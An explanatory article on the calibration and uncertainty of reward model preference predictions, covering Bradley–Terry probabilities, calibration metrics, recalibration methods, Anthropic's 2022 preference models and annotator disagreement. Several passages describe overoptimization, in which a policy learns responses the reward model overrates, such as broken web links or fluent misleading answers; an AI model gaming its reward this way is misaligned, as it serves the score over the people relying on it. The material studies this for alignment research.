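# Calibration and uncertainty of reward model preference predictions

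## What a reward model's probability means and how its calibration is measured

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model on those comparisons, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. The reward model replaces human judges in this last step because people could not read and compare every response produced during training.

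A reward model's score for a single response has no unit and means little alone. The difference between its scores for two responses to the same prompt, called the margin, implies a probability that a person would prefer the first response to the second. Calibration is how closely these predicted probabilities match the frequencies observed in fresh human labels. For example, if a model is well calibrated, people prefer the favoured response in about 80% of the pairs where the model gave it an 80% chance.

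*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, describes two main uses for a reward model's uncertainty estimates. Because human comparisons are expensive, developers can use the estimates to choose which pairs to send to annotators next. They can also steer the policy away from responses whose scores are highly uncertain, since reward models are imperfect. This second use is a response to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls.

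### From comparisons to probabilities

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ turns any margin d into a number between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, a margin of 1.39 gives 0.80 and a margin of 2.94 gives 0.95. Reversing the sign of the margin subtracts the result from 1, so −1.39 gives 0.20. The odds are e raised to the margin, so 1.39 means four to one and 2.94 means nineteen to one.

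Each training example holds a prompt, the response the annotator preferred and the one they rejected. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the log loss, the average of −log p over all pairs, where p is the probability the model gave to the preferred response. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With natural logarithms, the loss for a pair is 0.22 when p is 0.80, 0.69 when p is 0.50, and 3.00 when p is 0.05.

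The loss depends only on margins, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every margin and probability unchanged. The training data therefore cannot fix the zero point for a prompt, and a score of 3 on one prompt does not necessarily indicate a better response than a score of 1 on another. This free constant also causes trouble when scores from several reward models are compared directly. Doubling every score preserves the ranking of responses but makes the probabilities much more extreme. For example, a margin of 1.39 becomes 2.77, which raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.94.

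The formula also assumes that human preferences fit score margins that add up, so the margin between responses A and C equals the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. If A has a probability of 0.80 against B, and B has 0.80 against C, then A must have 0.94 against C. If people in fact prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and some miscalibration will remain however much data the developer collects.

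### One label per pair, or many

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition that most later work uses. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) applied this definition to reward models by treating the two responses as two classes. Confidence is the larger of the two preference probabilities, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1, and a prediction is correct if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response.

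A photograph of a bird has a correct label because it shows one species, but two decent answers to a question about the history of the bed may have no correct winner. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and states the assumption behind standard practice. Each pair has a preference probability, which is the share of people in the population who would choose the first response, and one annotator's label is a random draw from that population. If the true share is 0.60, even a flawless reward model will disagree with 40% of annotators.

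Under this assumption, single labels are enough to test calibration on average. Suppose a model predicts 0.80 for each of 100 pairs, and each pair has one label. The model passes if about 80 labels agree with it. But it could be that everybody agrees with the model on 50 of the pairs and only 60% of people agree with it on the other 50. Average agreement is still 0.80, so the model still passes, although its prediction is off by 0.20 on every pair. Single labels cannot reveal this error unless one knows beforehand how to sort the pairs into the two groups.

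With labels from many annotators on the same pair, one can compare the predicted probability that a response is preferred with the share of annotators who prefer it, which shows the 0.20 errors directly. Datasets that keep only the majority vote lose this information, since a 6-to-4 split then looks the same as a unanimous one. The shares are also noisy. With ten annotators and a true share of 0.80, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a gap of 0.10 on one pair is weak evidence of a prediction error, and one has to average over many pairs. The shares also describe only the population that the annotators represent.

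Careless annotation moves the probabilities for both kinds of label toward 0.5. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who attends to a fraction η of the pairs and guesses on the rest, so the label favours the first response with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. If 95% of attentive people prefer the first response and η = 0.8, this probability is 0.86. Because calibration is always relative to a particular source of labels, a reward model that outputs 0.86 for that pair is calibrated to the annotator's labels but underconfident about what attentive people prefer.

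### Measuring the gap

With finitely many pairs, almost no two predictions are exactly equal, so one cannot look up how often predictions of exactly 0.80 came true. The standard remedy is to sort predictions into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

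where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and n is the total. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 pairs in three bins.

| Pairs in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.064, or 6.4%. Nearly half of it comes from the smallest bin, which contains the model's most confident predictions. The largest gap in any bin, here 0.15, is called the maximum calibration error. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses where the average could hide a poorly calibrated region.

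With 500 pairs, the gap of 0.02 in the first bin is within one standard deviation of zero, so it is not evidence of miscalibration, but the gap in the third bin is nearly ten standard deviations. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance gaps in different bins don't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated model with these bins would still have an ECE of about 0.017 on average. ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, and LeVine and colleagues used 10. Small differences in ECE between papers, or between models on a small test set, are therefore weak evidence that calibration differs.

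A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points in the example lie below it, which means the model is overconfident rather than underconfident, a distinction the ECE alone can't make. The plain diagram doesn't show how many pairs each point represents.

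Preference datasets usually record each pair as "chosen" and "rejected", so the chosen response wins 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* therefore counts every pair twice, once in each order with the label reversed. A prediction of 0.95 with label 1 also enters as a prediction of 0.05 with label 0. The resulting diagram is symmetric about its centre, and overconfidence appears as a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left half and below it on the right. As long as no bin straddles 0.5, the ECE is the same as the one based on confidence.

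Counting each pair in both orders also exposes the main weakness of ECE, which is that a useless model can have an ECE of zero. A model that gives every response the same score predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. Exactly half of the labels in the doubled dataset are 1, so the model's ECE is zero on any dataset.

The Brier score and the log loss both detect this problem. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The log loss is the same one used in training, computed on test data. Lower is better for both, and in expectation a model gets the best possible value only by predicting the true probabilities. The constant model has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. The model in the table has a worse ECE but does better on both, with 0.221 and 0.652 (treating each bin's average confidence as the prediction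 for all its pairs). Replacing its predictions with the true accuracies of 0.58, 0.72 and 0.80 lowers the scores to 0.214 and 0.618. Only this reduction is due to calibration; the rest of each score reflects how often the model picks the right response and how hard the pairs are, and adjusting the probabilities within these bins can't remove it.

AUROC is the usual measure of whether a model is more confident on the pairs it gets right than on those it gets wrong. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when every correct prediction has higher confidence than every incorrect one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a study of language models on multiple-choice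 questions, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because AUROC does not depend on calibration. In the example, AUROC is 0.61, so a developer who set aside the least confident predictions for human review would find slightly more errors among them than among the same number picked at random.

### Why training tends to produce overconfidence

With unlimited data, the log loss is lowest at the true probabilities. But training data are limited, and a large neural network can often rank every training pair correctly. Once it does, doubling all the scores always lowers the loss by making each correct prediction more confident, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Guo and colleagues describe this mechanism for classifiers in general.

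The same growth does harm on new pairs, because the model ranks some of them wrongly. The table shows this for a model whose margins are all the same size and which ranks 80% of new pairs correctly.

| Margin | Implied probability | Log loss on training pairs, all ranked correctly | Log loss on new pairs, 80% ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
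| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.60 |

The third column falls from top to bottom. The fourth is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the predicted probability matches the actual accuracy, and then rises above 0.69, the loss of a model that always predicts 50%. Accuracy is 80% in every row, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss this rise in loss.

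Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in an image classifier with 110 layers. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate improved from 29% to 27%. They also found that deeper and wider networks were less well calibrated, as were networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), though they say they cannot claim causality. Their networks classified images and documents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models, but the mechanism does because a reward model minimizes the same kind of loss. It can do more harm with preference labels because people disagree. Where they split 60 to 40, a network that fits each label with near certainty has memorized chance variation in the labels instead of learning the 60% probability.

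### Recalibration

If the ranking is good and only the size of the margins is wrong, three common methods can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. They require labelled pairs that the model did not train on.

**Temperature scaling** divides every margin by one number T, so that p = σ(d/T). A T above 1 shrinks the margins. In the example, a T of 2.12 reduces the third bin's margin from 2.94 to 1.39 and its prediction from 0.95 to 0.80, which matches its accuracy. The same T overcorrects the other two bins: 0.80 becomes 0.66 where the accuracy is 0.72, and 0.60 becomes 0.55 where it is 0.58. No single T can correct all three bins, because their margins are off by different factors. In practice, one picks the T with the lowest log loss over all the labelled pairs, which is about 1.81 in the example and cuts the ECE from 0.064 to 0.031.

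**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, in p = σ(a·d + b). For preference pairs, b should be zero, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of d and must turn p into 1 − p. Platt scaling then reduces to temperature scaling with a = 1/T. A clearly nonzero b would suggest that something in the data depends on position, such as annotators favouring whichever response appears first.

**Histogram binning** sorts the labelled pairs into bins by predicted probability and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin, without fitting a formula. Predictions of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 become 0.58, 0.72 and 0.80. The ECE is zero by construction on the pairs used for the fit, so the correction has to be tested on other pairs. The method can follow a curve of any shape, but every bin needs enough labels for a stable frequency.

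In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling, the simplest method, worked surprisingly well. Most of their networks began with an ECE between 4% and 10%. The worst, an image classifier with 100 classes, went from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 2.7% with histogram binning. On a set of news articles, binning did better, reducing ECE from 8.0% to 3.6%, compared with 4.1% for temperature scaling. A much more flexible method, with thousands of parameters, left the 100-class image classifier with a higher ECE than it had without correction.

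Researchers have since applied both approaches to reward models. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature for each model on 11,026 pairs and measures log loss and Brier score on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. Keeping the prompts separate matters because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Liu and colleagues applied histogram binning to two open reward models, fitting 30 bins of equal size on half of each dataset. The datasets have 83,000 and 77,000 pairs, so each bin had well over a thousand labels. On the held-out half, the corrected probabilities matched the observed frequencies more closely than the original ones did.

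Liu and colleagues then used the corrected probabilities as estimates of the population's preference on each individual pair. The correction doesn't guarantee that these estimates are accurate, because binning only makes the average right within each bin. A bin at 0.80 may still mix unanimous pairs with pairs that split people 60 to 40. The approximation may be good enough for their purpose of estimating how many labels a company must inspect to catch a careless annotator, but it isn't evidence that a reward model can identify which pairs people disagree about.

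A second limit is that temperature scaling preserves the order of predictions by confidence, so it can improve calibration but not a model's ability to flag its own errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) demonstrates this with language models that screen content for safety. Their best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which indicates a great deal of overconfidence, and scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The curve relating the share of items sent to human reviewers to the errors among the remaining items did not change.

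### Two kinds of uncertainty

A preference probability near 0.5 can mean that people are split between the two responses or that the model has not learned which one they prefer. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in human judgments and cannot be removed by collecting more data. They call the second epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

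One model's probability does not distinguish them, but comparing several models can help. Suppose a developer trains three reward models for the same task from different random starting points and tests them on two pairs. The models give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first pair, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the second. Both averages are 0.5, so the pairs look alike to anyone who sees only the average. But all three models predict a toss-up on the first pair, while two of them give strong and opposite predictions on the second, so at least one of those two must be badly wrong.

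*RewardUQ* gives the standard way to quantify epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It splits the total variance of the label into the variance of the models' predictions, which is epistemic, and the average of p(1 − p) over the models, which is aleatoric. When the average prediction is 0.5, the total variance is always 0.25. For the first pair, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For the second, they are about 0.107 and 0.143. An annotation budget does the most good on pairs like the second, because new labels there should bring the models' predictions closer together. New labels on the first pair would mostly confirm that its labels are evenly divided.

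The numbers describe the models' predictions, and they are reliable only to the extent that the models are independent. Three models trained on the same data can all predict 0.5 because none of them learned enough to predict the preference, and the calculation would count that as human disagreement. Finding out whether people really disagree about the first pair requires asking several people.

How much uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on the statistical model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, each response has a fixed score and only the final choice is random. Some researchers instead give each response a distribution of scores with its own variance. *RewardUQ* shows that this flattens the logistic curve, so as the scores get noisier, the same difference in average score gives a probability closer to 0.5. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from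 this more general model, in which the response with the higher score wins, and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case under particular assumptions about the distributions.

Some methods report a range for each preference probability. One can test this range much as one tests the probability itself, by checking whether observed frequencies fall within it.

### Optimizing a policy against the scores

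The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

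Without a constraint, this process will find whatever scores highly, including responses unlike any that annotators compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, called the reference policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the current policy writes. The ratio π/π_ref is the probability that the current policy writes a given response divided by the probability that the reference policy does. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy could write only two responses and moved from 50/50 to 80/20, the KL divergence would be 0.19, and at 95/5 it would be 0.49.

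The size of the margins affects the trained policy. For a given β, the best policy is exactly the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change this policy, but changing their scale does. If β is 1 and two responses start at 50/50, a margin of 1.39 moves the policy to 80/20, while an overconfident reward model that gives a margin of 2.94 for the same pair moves it to 95/5. Overstating the margin by this factor of 2.12 has the same effect as making the penalty 2.12 times too weak.

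In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) question why Bradley–Terry, a formula for matches between players, should suit data in which each response is compared with very few others. They prove that neural reward models based on Bradley–Terry converge as data grow, but argue that the formula is not a necessary choice, because optimization needs only the right order of responses, not accurate probabilities, and a simple classifier can supply that order too. This is plainly right for best-of-n, because the top response stays on top under any change that preserves the order. It is only partly right with a KL penalty. A developer can undo a uniform stretching of the scores by raising β, but if the reward model exaggerates some margins by a factor of 1.3 and others by 2.1, as in the worked example, no single β corrects both.

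Optimizing a policy against the reward model also makes earlier calibration measurements less reliable. Guo and colleagues state that all their recalibration methods require the labelled pairs used for fitting to come from the same distribution as the later predictions. Policy training breaks this condition by design, since each update makes some responses more common and others rarer. These changes depend on the reward model's scores, so the responses that gain most include those it overrates. A temperature fitted on the reference policy's responses may therefore be wrong for those the policy writes a thousand updates later. Checking this requires collecting human labels on-policy, that is, on responses from the policy at its current stage, and measuring calibration again.

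## Anthropic's preference models of 2022 and later checks on open models

The AI company Anthropic made an early measurement of reward model calibration while training a chat assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the predictions of their reward models, which they call preference models, with crowdworkers' choices and found a close match. This mattered to them because they wanted to use increases in reward to predict how often people would prefer the new policy to the old one.

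### The 2022 calibration study

The crowdworkers held conversations with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At every turn, a worker chose between two responses. In the helpfulness task, the worker chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse one. The dataset used for most of the study has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, each judged by one worker.

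Workers also marked how strong their preference was, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest mark, so their calibration result leaves out the closest calls. The result also reflects a narrow group of people, since roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data when Anthropic was selecting its regular workers. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a model that predicts the workers' preferences well could predict other people's much less well.

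For the calibration test, the team trained on 65% of the data and kept 35% (roughly 49,000 pairs) for testing, instead of the usual 5%, to get better statistics. They plotted the model's accuracy against the margin, next to the logistic curve that a calibrated model should follow. This is a reliability diagram with the margin on the horizontal axis in place of the probability.

Models trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on the mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly underconfident. If the underconfidence were uniform, temperature scaling with a T below 1 would correct it. Bai and colleagues do not explain why the mixture did worse. They describe the match from the plot without giving an ECE, so readers can't compare it numerically with later results.

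Underconfidence is surprising because training tends to inflate margins. A plausible reason is that Anthropic trained the models for a single pass over the data to limit overfitting, so they had little chance to memorize individual labels. Anthropic did not test this explanation in the study.

The preference models were only moderately accurate, despite their good calibration. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results gives an accuracy of about 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. A calibrated model with that accuracy has an average confidence of 72%, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.94. Most of the evidence for calibration therefore comes from fairly small margins.

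The team trusted the scores to encode human preference probabilities "at least on-distribution with the training set", and only within the range of scores that the test covered. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward higher scores, and later in the same work the team reports that the models become progressively less calibrated at those scores, which they attribute to a lack of data.

### Two reward models from one dataset

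People can check directly when the scores stop being reliable by comparing responses from different stages of training. Because this is slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also devised a test that needs no new labels. They split the existing comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained a policy using rewards from one model and scored its responses with the other, which had no influence on the policy's training.

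They ran the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, against a reward model of the policy's own size. Judges of all seven sizes scored every policy. Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of several thousand samples before comparing the curves.

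The two scores rose together at first. In the main runs they stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the judge. The same gap eventually appeared in all the runs. The policy had probably found responses that the reward model used for training overrated because of peculiarities in its half of the data. The judge learned from other comparisons, so it was less likely to overrate the same responses.

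Larger reward models were more robust to having policies trained against them. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter judge. Larger judges also distinguished more sharply between better and worse policies.

The scores probably became unreliable earlier than the estimated 150,000 samples. Both halves of the data came from the same workers, who, for example, often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. If both reward models learned to score such addresses highly, a policy could raise both scores by adding more of them, without becoming more useful. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways. Agreement between the scores is therefore only weak evidence against overoptimization, though a gap between them is good evidence for it.

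When crowdworkers compared policies from different stages of a later training run, they preferred the later policies by less than the reward scores had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy in training wrote only the final response to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the human test the competing policies wrote every response. The reward model's average scores on the crowdworkers' conversations were considerably closer to the human result. So "on-distribution" has to cover the whole conversation as well as the final response.

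To remedy this, Anthropic collected new comparisons of responses from recently trained policies and retrained the reward model, roughly every week for about five weeks. The final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the original language model, 70% of pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% of pairs from the newly trained policies. Accuracy can decline like this even if the model is calibrated, as long as it gives smaller margins when two good responses are hard to tell apart. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model had seen the newer responses. This result supports the remedy, but the comparison measured the policy's quality, not the reward model's calibration.

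### Later measurements on open models

These results describe one company's models from 2022. In February 2025, Liu and colleagues applied histogram binning to open reward models whose calibration could be improved, unlike that of Anthropic's helpfulness models on Anthropic's data. Each pair had one reference label, the winner recorded in the dataset.

Liu and colleagues then estimated preference probabilities for four public datasets, either by correcting an open reward model or by using probabilities that came with the data. In three of them (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra), most pairs were ambiguous, and most probabilities in PKU were near 0.5. In the fourth, Skywork, most preferences were clear. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on both PKU and Skywork and still have very different margins on them. High confidence on Skywork is not suspicious if people agree on its pairs, but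 the same confidence on PKU would be a serious error.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, trains a language model as a reward model that rates a response from 1 to 9, and keeps the probability of every rating instead of only the most likely one. The probability that response A beats response B is then the total probability of all combinations in which A's rating is higher.

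Suppose A gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, while B gets a 7 or a 6 with probability 0.5 each. A wins whenever it gets an 8, which has probability 0.60. B wins only if it gets a 7 and A gets a 6, which has probability 0.20. They tie with the remaining probability of 0.20. Because the two winning probabilities do not add up to 1, comparing them with forced human choices requires first deciding how to divide the ties. An even division would give A a preference probability of 0.70.

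A second training method adds labels that sort responses into three tiers: bad (ratings 1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9). It trains the model to put its probability in the correct tier. The calibration test groups the model's ratings into the same tiers and compares them with tier labels that human reviewers and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had verified. The responses came from RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models. The table also includes the models' accuracy at picking the better response in a RewardBench pair.

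| Model | Accuracy in the tier test | ECE | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.56% | 26.72% | not given |
| Ordinal model | 81.04% | 10.62% | 91.3% |
| Ordinal model with tier training | 90.90% | 5.18% | 88.9% |

ECE fell sharply, from 26.72% to 5.18%, on a test of whether the model is appropriately confident that a response is bad, normal or good. Bai and colleagues measured how often a worker picks the higher-scoring of two responses. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, for example by sorting responses reliably into tiers while greatly exaggerating the differences within the good tier. The 5.18% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model's preference probabilities are within about 5 points of human agreement rates.

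The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence for the new method. The baseline is apparently the language model before any reward training, so a large improvement is unsurprising. The test doesn't include a Bradley–Terry reward model, so it can't show that ordinal ratings produce better calibration than the usual approach. GPT-4o also supplied most of the tier labels for training on general data, so some of the final improvement may come from learning GPT-4o's standards.

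The last two rows still show that tier training halved the ECE while accuracy on pairs fell by 2.4 percentage points. Calibration in this sense and ordering are therefore separate, and a developer can improve one while losing some of the other. The effect on ordering varied between benchmarks. On one with verifiable answers, tier training raised the same model's accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3%.

### Other meanings of "calibrated"

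Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *InfAlign* that reward models are typically miscalibrated. One of the models they tested was trained on 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but their result does not necessarily contradict the 2022 finding because they define calibration differently. They define a response's calibrated reward as the probability that it scores higher than another response drawn from the reference policy for the same prompt, with ties counting half. A response that outscores 90% of the alternatives should have a reward of 0.9.

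The test plotted scores against ranks for 100 responses to each of 10 random prompts. On most prompts the points were far from a straight diagonal, and the shape of the deviation varied by prompt. The comparison uses no human labels. It shows that the scores are not evenly spread, but even a reward model with perfect preference probabilities need not produce evenly spread scores.

Suppose 100 responses to a prompt are almost equally good. A model with calibrated preference probabilities gives them nearly identical scores, because people would be almost evenly split on every pair. Balashankar and colleagues would call these scores miscalibrated and replace them with ranks, which still give the best response a reward near 1 and the worst a reward near 0.

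Replacing scores with ranks preserves the order of the responses and puts all prompts on a common scale. Applying an increasing function to the scores first, such as doubling them or squaring positive scores, doesn't change the ranks. In practice the ranks are estimates, since the method compares each response with only 100 samples from the reference policy. The paper's error bound implies that, with 95% probability, every estimated rank for a given prompt is within about 0.14 of its true value.

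Researchers also use "calibrating" a reward model to mean correcting its preference for answers that sound confident. Bai and colleagues found this bias in a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their reward model was right on 86% of them but confidently wrong on three, and in all three it preferred a thorough-sounding, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. The worst case was a question about how a US presidential election works. The better response said it didn't know and suggested a web search, while the worse one gave a fluent explanation with several errors.

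Anthropic's researchers had written that misleading answer themselves, so it was probably unlike the model-generated responses in the training data. Temperature scaling can't correct such a bias, because it doesn't change which response scores higher. Correcting the bias could even make a model less well calibrated to crowdworkers' preferences, if the workers prefer confident answers and don't check the facts.

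### Whether the right order is enough

Anthropic cared about calibration because it would let a developer judge progress from the reward curve without collecting new human comparisons at each stage. If the scores are calibrated, a policy whose responses score 1 point higher than the old policy's should win 73% of comparisons, and one whose responses score 2 points higher should win 88%.

Sun, Shen and Ton's argument that optimization needs only the correct order of responses doesn't really conflict with this, because predicting a win rate is a different task from improving a policy. The order alone is enough to predict that the new policy is better, but not by how much.

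The average gain in score does not reliably predict the win rate, even when the scores are calibrated. If the new policy's response is 1 point better on every prompt, it should win 73% of the time. If it is 4 points better on half the prompts and 2 points worse on the other half, the average gain is still 1, but the expected win rate is only 55%. It is safer to convert each margin to a probability and then average the probabilities. In Anthropic's data, replacing the average scores with the reward model's individual choices made little difference, so averaging was probably not a major source of error there.

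Best-of-n needs only the order, and Balashankar and colleagues give a formula for its effect: the procedure multiplies a response's original probability by n·C^(n−1), where C is the response's rank between 0 and 1. With n = 4, a response at rank 0.5 becomes half as likely as before, and one at rank 0.9 becomes about 2.9 times as likely. The scores enter only through the rank. (The formula treats individual responses as very unlikely, which is a good approximation for long texts.)

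Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on more than the order of the scores, and experiments by Balashankar and colleagues provide evidence for this. They trained policies on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, converting the scores to ranks and, in some runs, applying an increasing function to the ranks. Neither step changes the order of responses to a prompt, apart from ties created by estimating the ranks, so the trained policies should have been about equally good if only order mattered. But training on the plain ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than existing methods on both dialogue tasks, and about the same on summaries. When the final system used best-of-4 sampling, training on a steep exponential function of the ranks did better still, with win rates up to 3% higher than the best competing method on helpfulness and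 up to 8% higher on summaries.

These win rates come from a larger language model's judgments, which agreed with human labels on about 77% of pairs, so small differences should be treated with caution. Still, scale clearly mattered, but the scales that worked best were not the ones that encode human preference probabilities. The best scale also depended on how the developer planned to use the policy afterwards.

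Using ranks has a drawback that these experiments could easily fail to show. Balashankar and colleagues prove that plain ranks are the best reward for maximizing the win rate minus a KL penalty, but their win rate counts the higher-scoring response as the certain winner, and people are not that consistent. For example, suppose two prompts each have two responses, A and B, that the reference policy writes equally often. On the first prompt, 52.5% of people prefer A, and on the second, 95% do. The table gives the difference in reward between A and B under three definitions of the reward.

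| People who prefer A | Calibrated score | Rank | Expected human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The last column uses the share of people who would prefer the response to one drawn from the reference policy. All three definitions put A ahead on both prompts. Reward based on rank pushes the policy equally hard to change on both, although almost nobody benefits from the change on the first. The expected human win rate puts 18 times as much weight on the second prompt as on the first, but a developer can compute it only from accurate preference probabilities. Calibration can therefore help a developer decide where a limited departure from the reference policy is worthwhile, even if the raw score is not the ideal reward.

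Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and that they did so because earlier work had. They thought it might be better to penalize bad responses more heavily. Their KL coefficient was only 0.001, so a margin of 0.01 would allow the optimal policy to favour one response over another by about 22,000 to one. They stopped training long before the policy reached that optimum, so the length of training limited the policy's movement far more than the penalty did, and the exact relation between margins and the penalty mattered little.

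Some other uses depend on probabilities more directly. Liu and colleagues studied how many labels a company must inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who guesses on 20% of pairs. They derive a lower bound on the combined rate of the two possible errors, passing the careless annotator and failing the careful one. The bound falls to 10% only after about 1,900 labels for pairs on which 60% of people agree, and after about 150 for pairs with 80% agreement. An overconfident reward model that reports 80% where the truth is 60% would therefore lead the company to underestimate the number of labels needed by more than a factor of ten, even if the model ordered every pair correctly.

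Even perfect preference probabilities cannot show whether both responses are bad, because the zero point of the reward score is arbitrary. A rule that accepts any response above a fixed score therefore needs other information. The ordinal model's tier labels address this need, and its low ECE is more relevant to such a rule than to predicting human choices between two responses.

For a developer who only wants to choose a reward model for training, accuracy may be the better guide. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations to test which measurements of a reward model predict the quality of the language models trained with it. Accuracy predicted that quality better than confidence-based measures did. This supports Sun, Shen and Ton's emphasis on order, but comparing different reward models doesn't show what would happen if a developer corrected the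 scale of a single model and retrained the policy.

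## Pairs on which human annotators disagree

In Anthropic's 2022 data, one worker judged each pair, so nobody could tell which pairs the workers would have disagreed on. Other developers collect several votes per pair and can train on one annotator's vote, the majority's choice, or a soft label, which is the share of annotators who preferred a response. This choice changes the margin that training aims for.

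### How the label sets the margin

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. If the label is one random person's vote, A wins 70% of the time, and the log loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85. If the label is the majority choice of five random people, A wins 84% of the time, and the best margin is 1.64. As the panel grows, it almost always chooses A, and the best margin increases without limit. The table shows the margin that minimizes the loss, with A's chance of winning the label in brackets.

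| People who prefer A | One random vote | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 (55%) | 0.38 (59%) | 0.82 (69%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 1.64 (84%) | 4.03 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 4.75 (99%) | 15.6 (nearly 100%) |

Soft labels train a reward model toward the same margins as single votes, but with less noise. The log loss is linear in the label, so a soft label of 0.8 has the same effect as four votes for A and one for B, each with a fifth of the weight. A majority label requires as many votes as a soft label but doesn't record how they were split.

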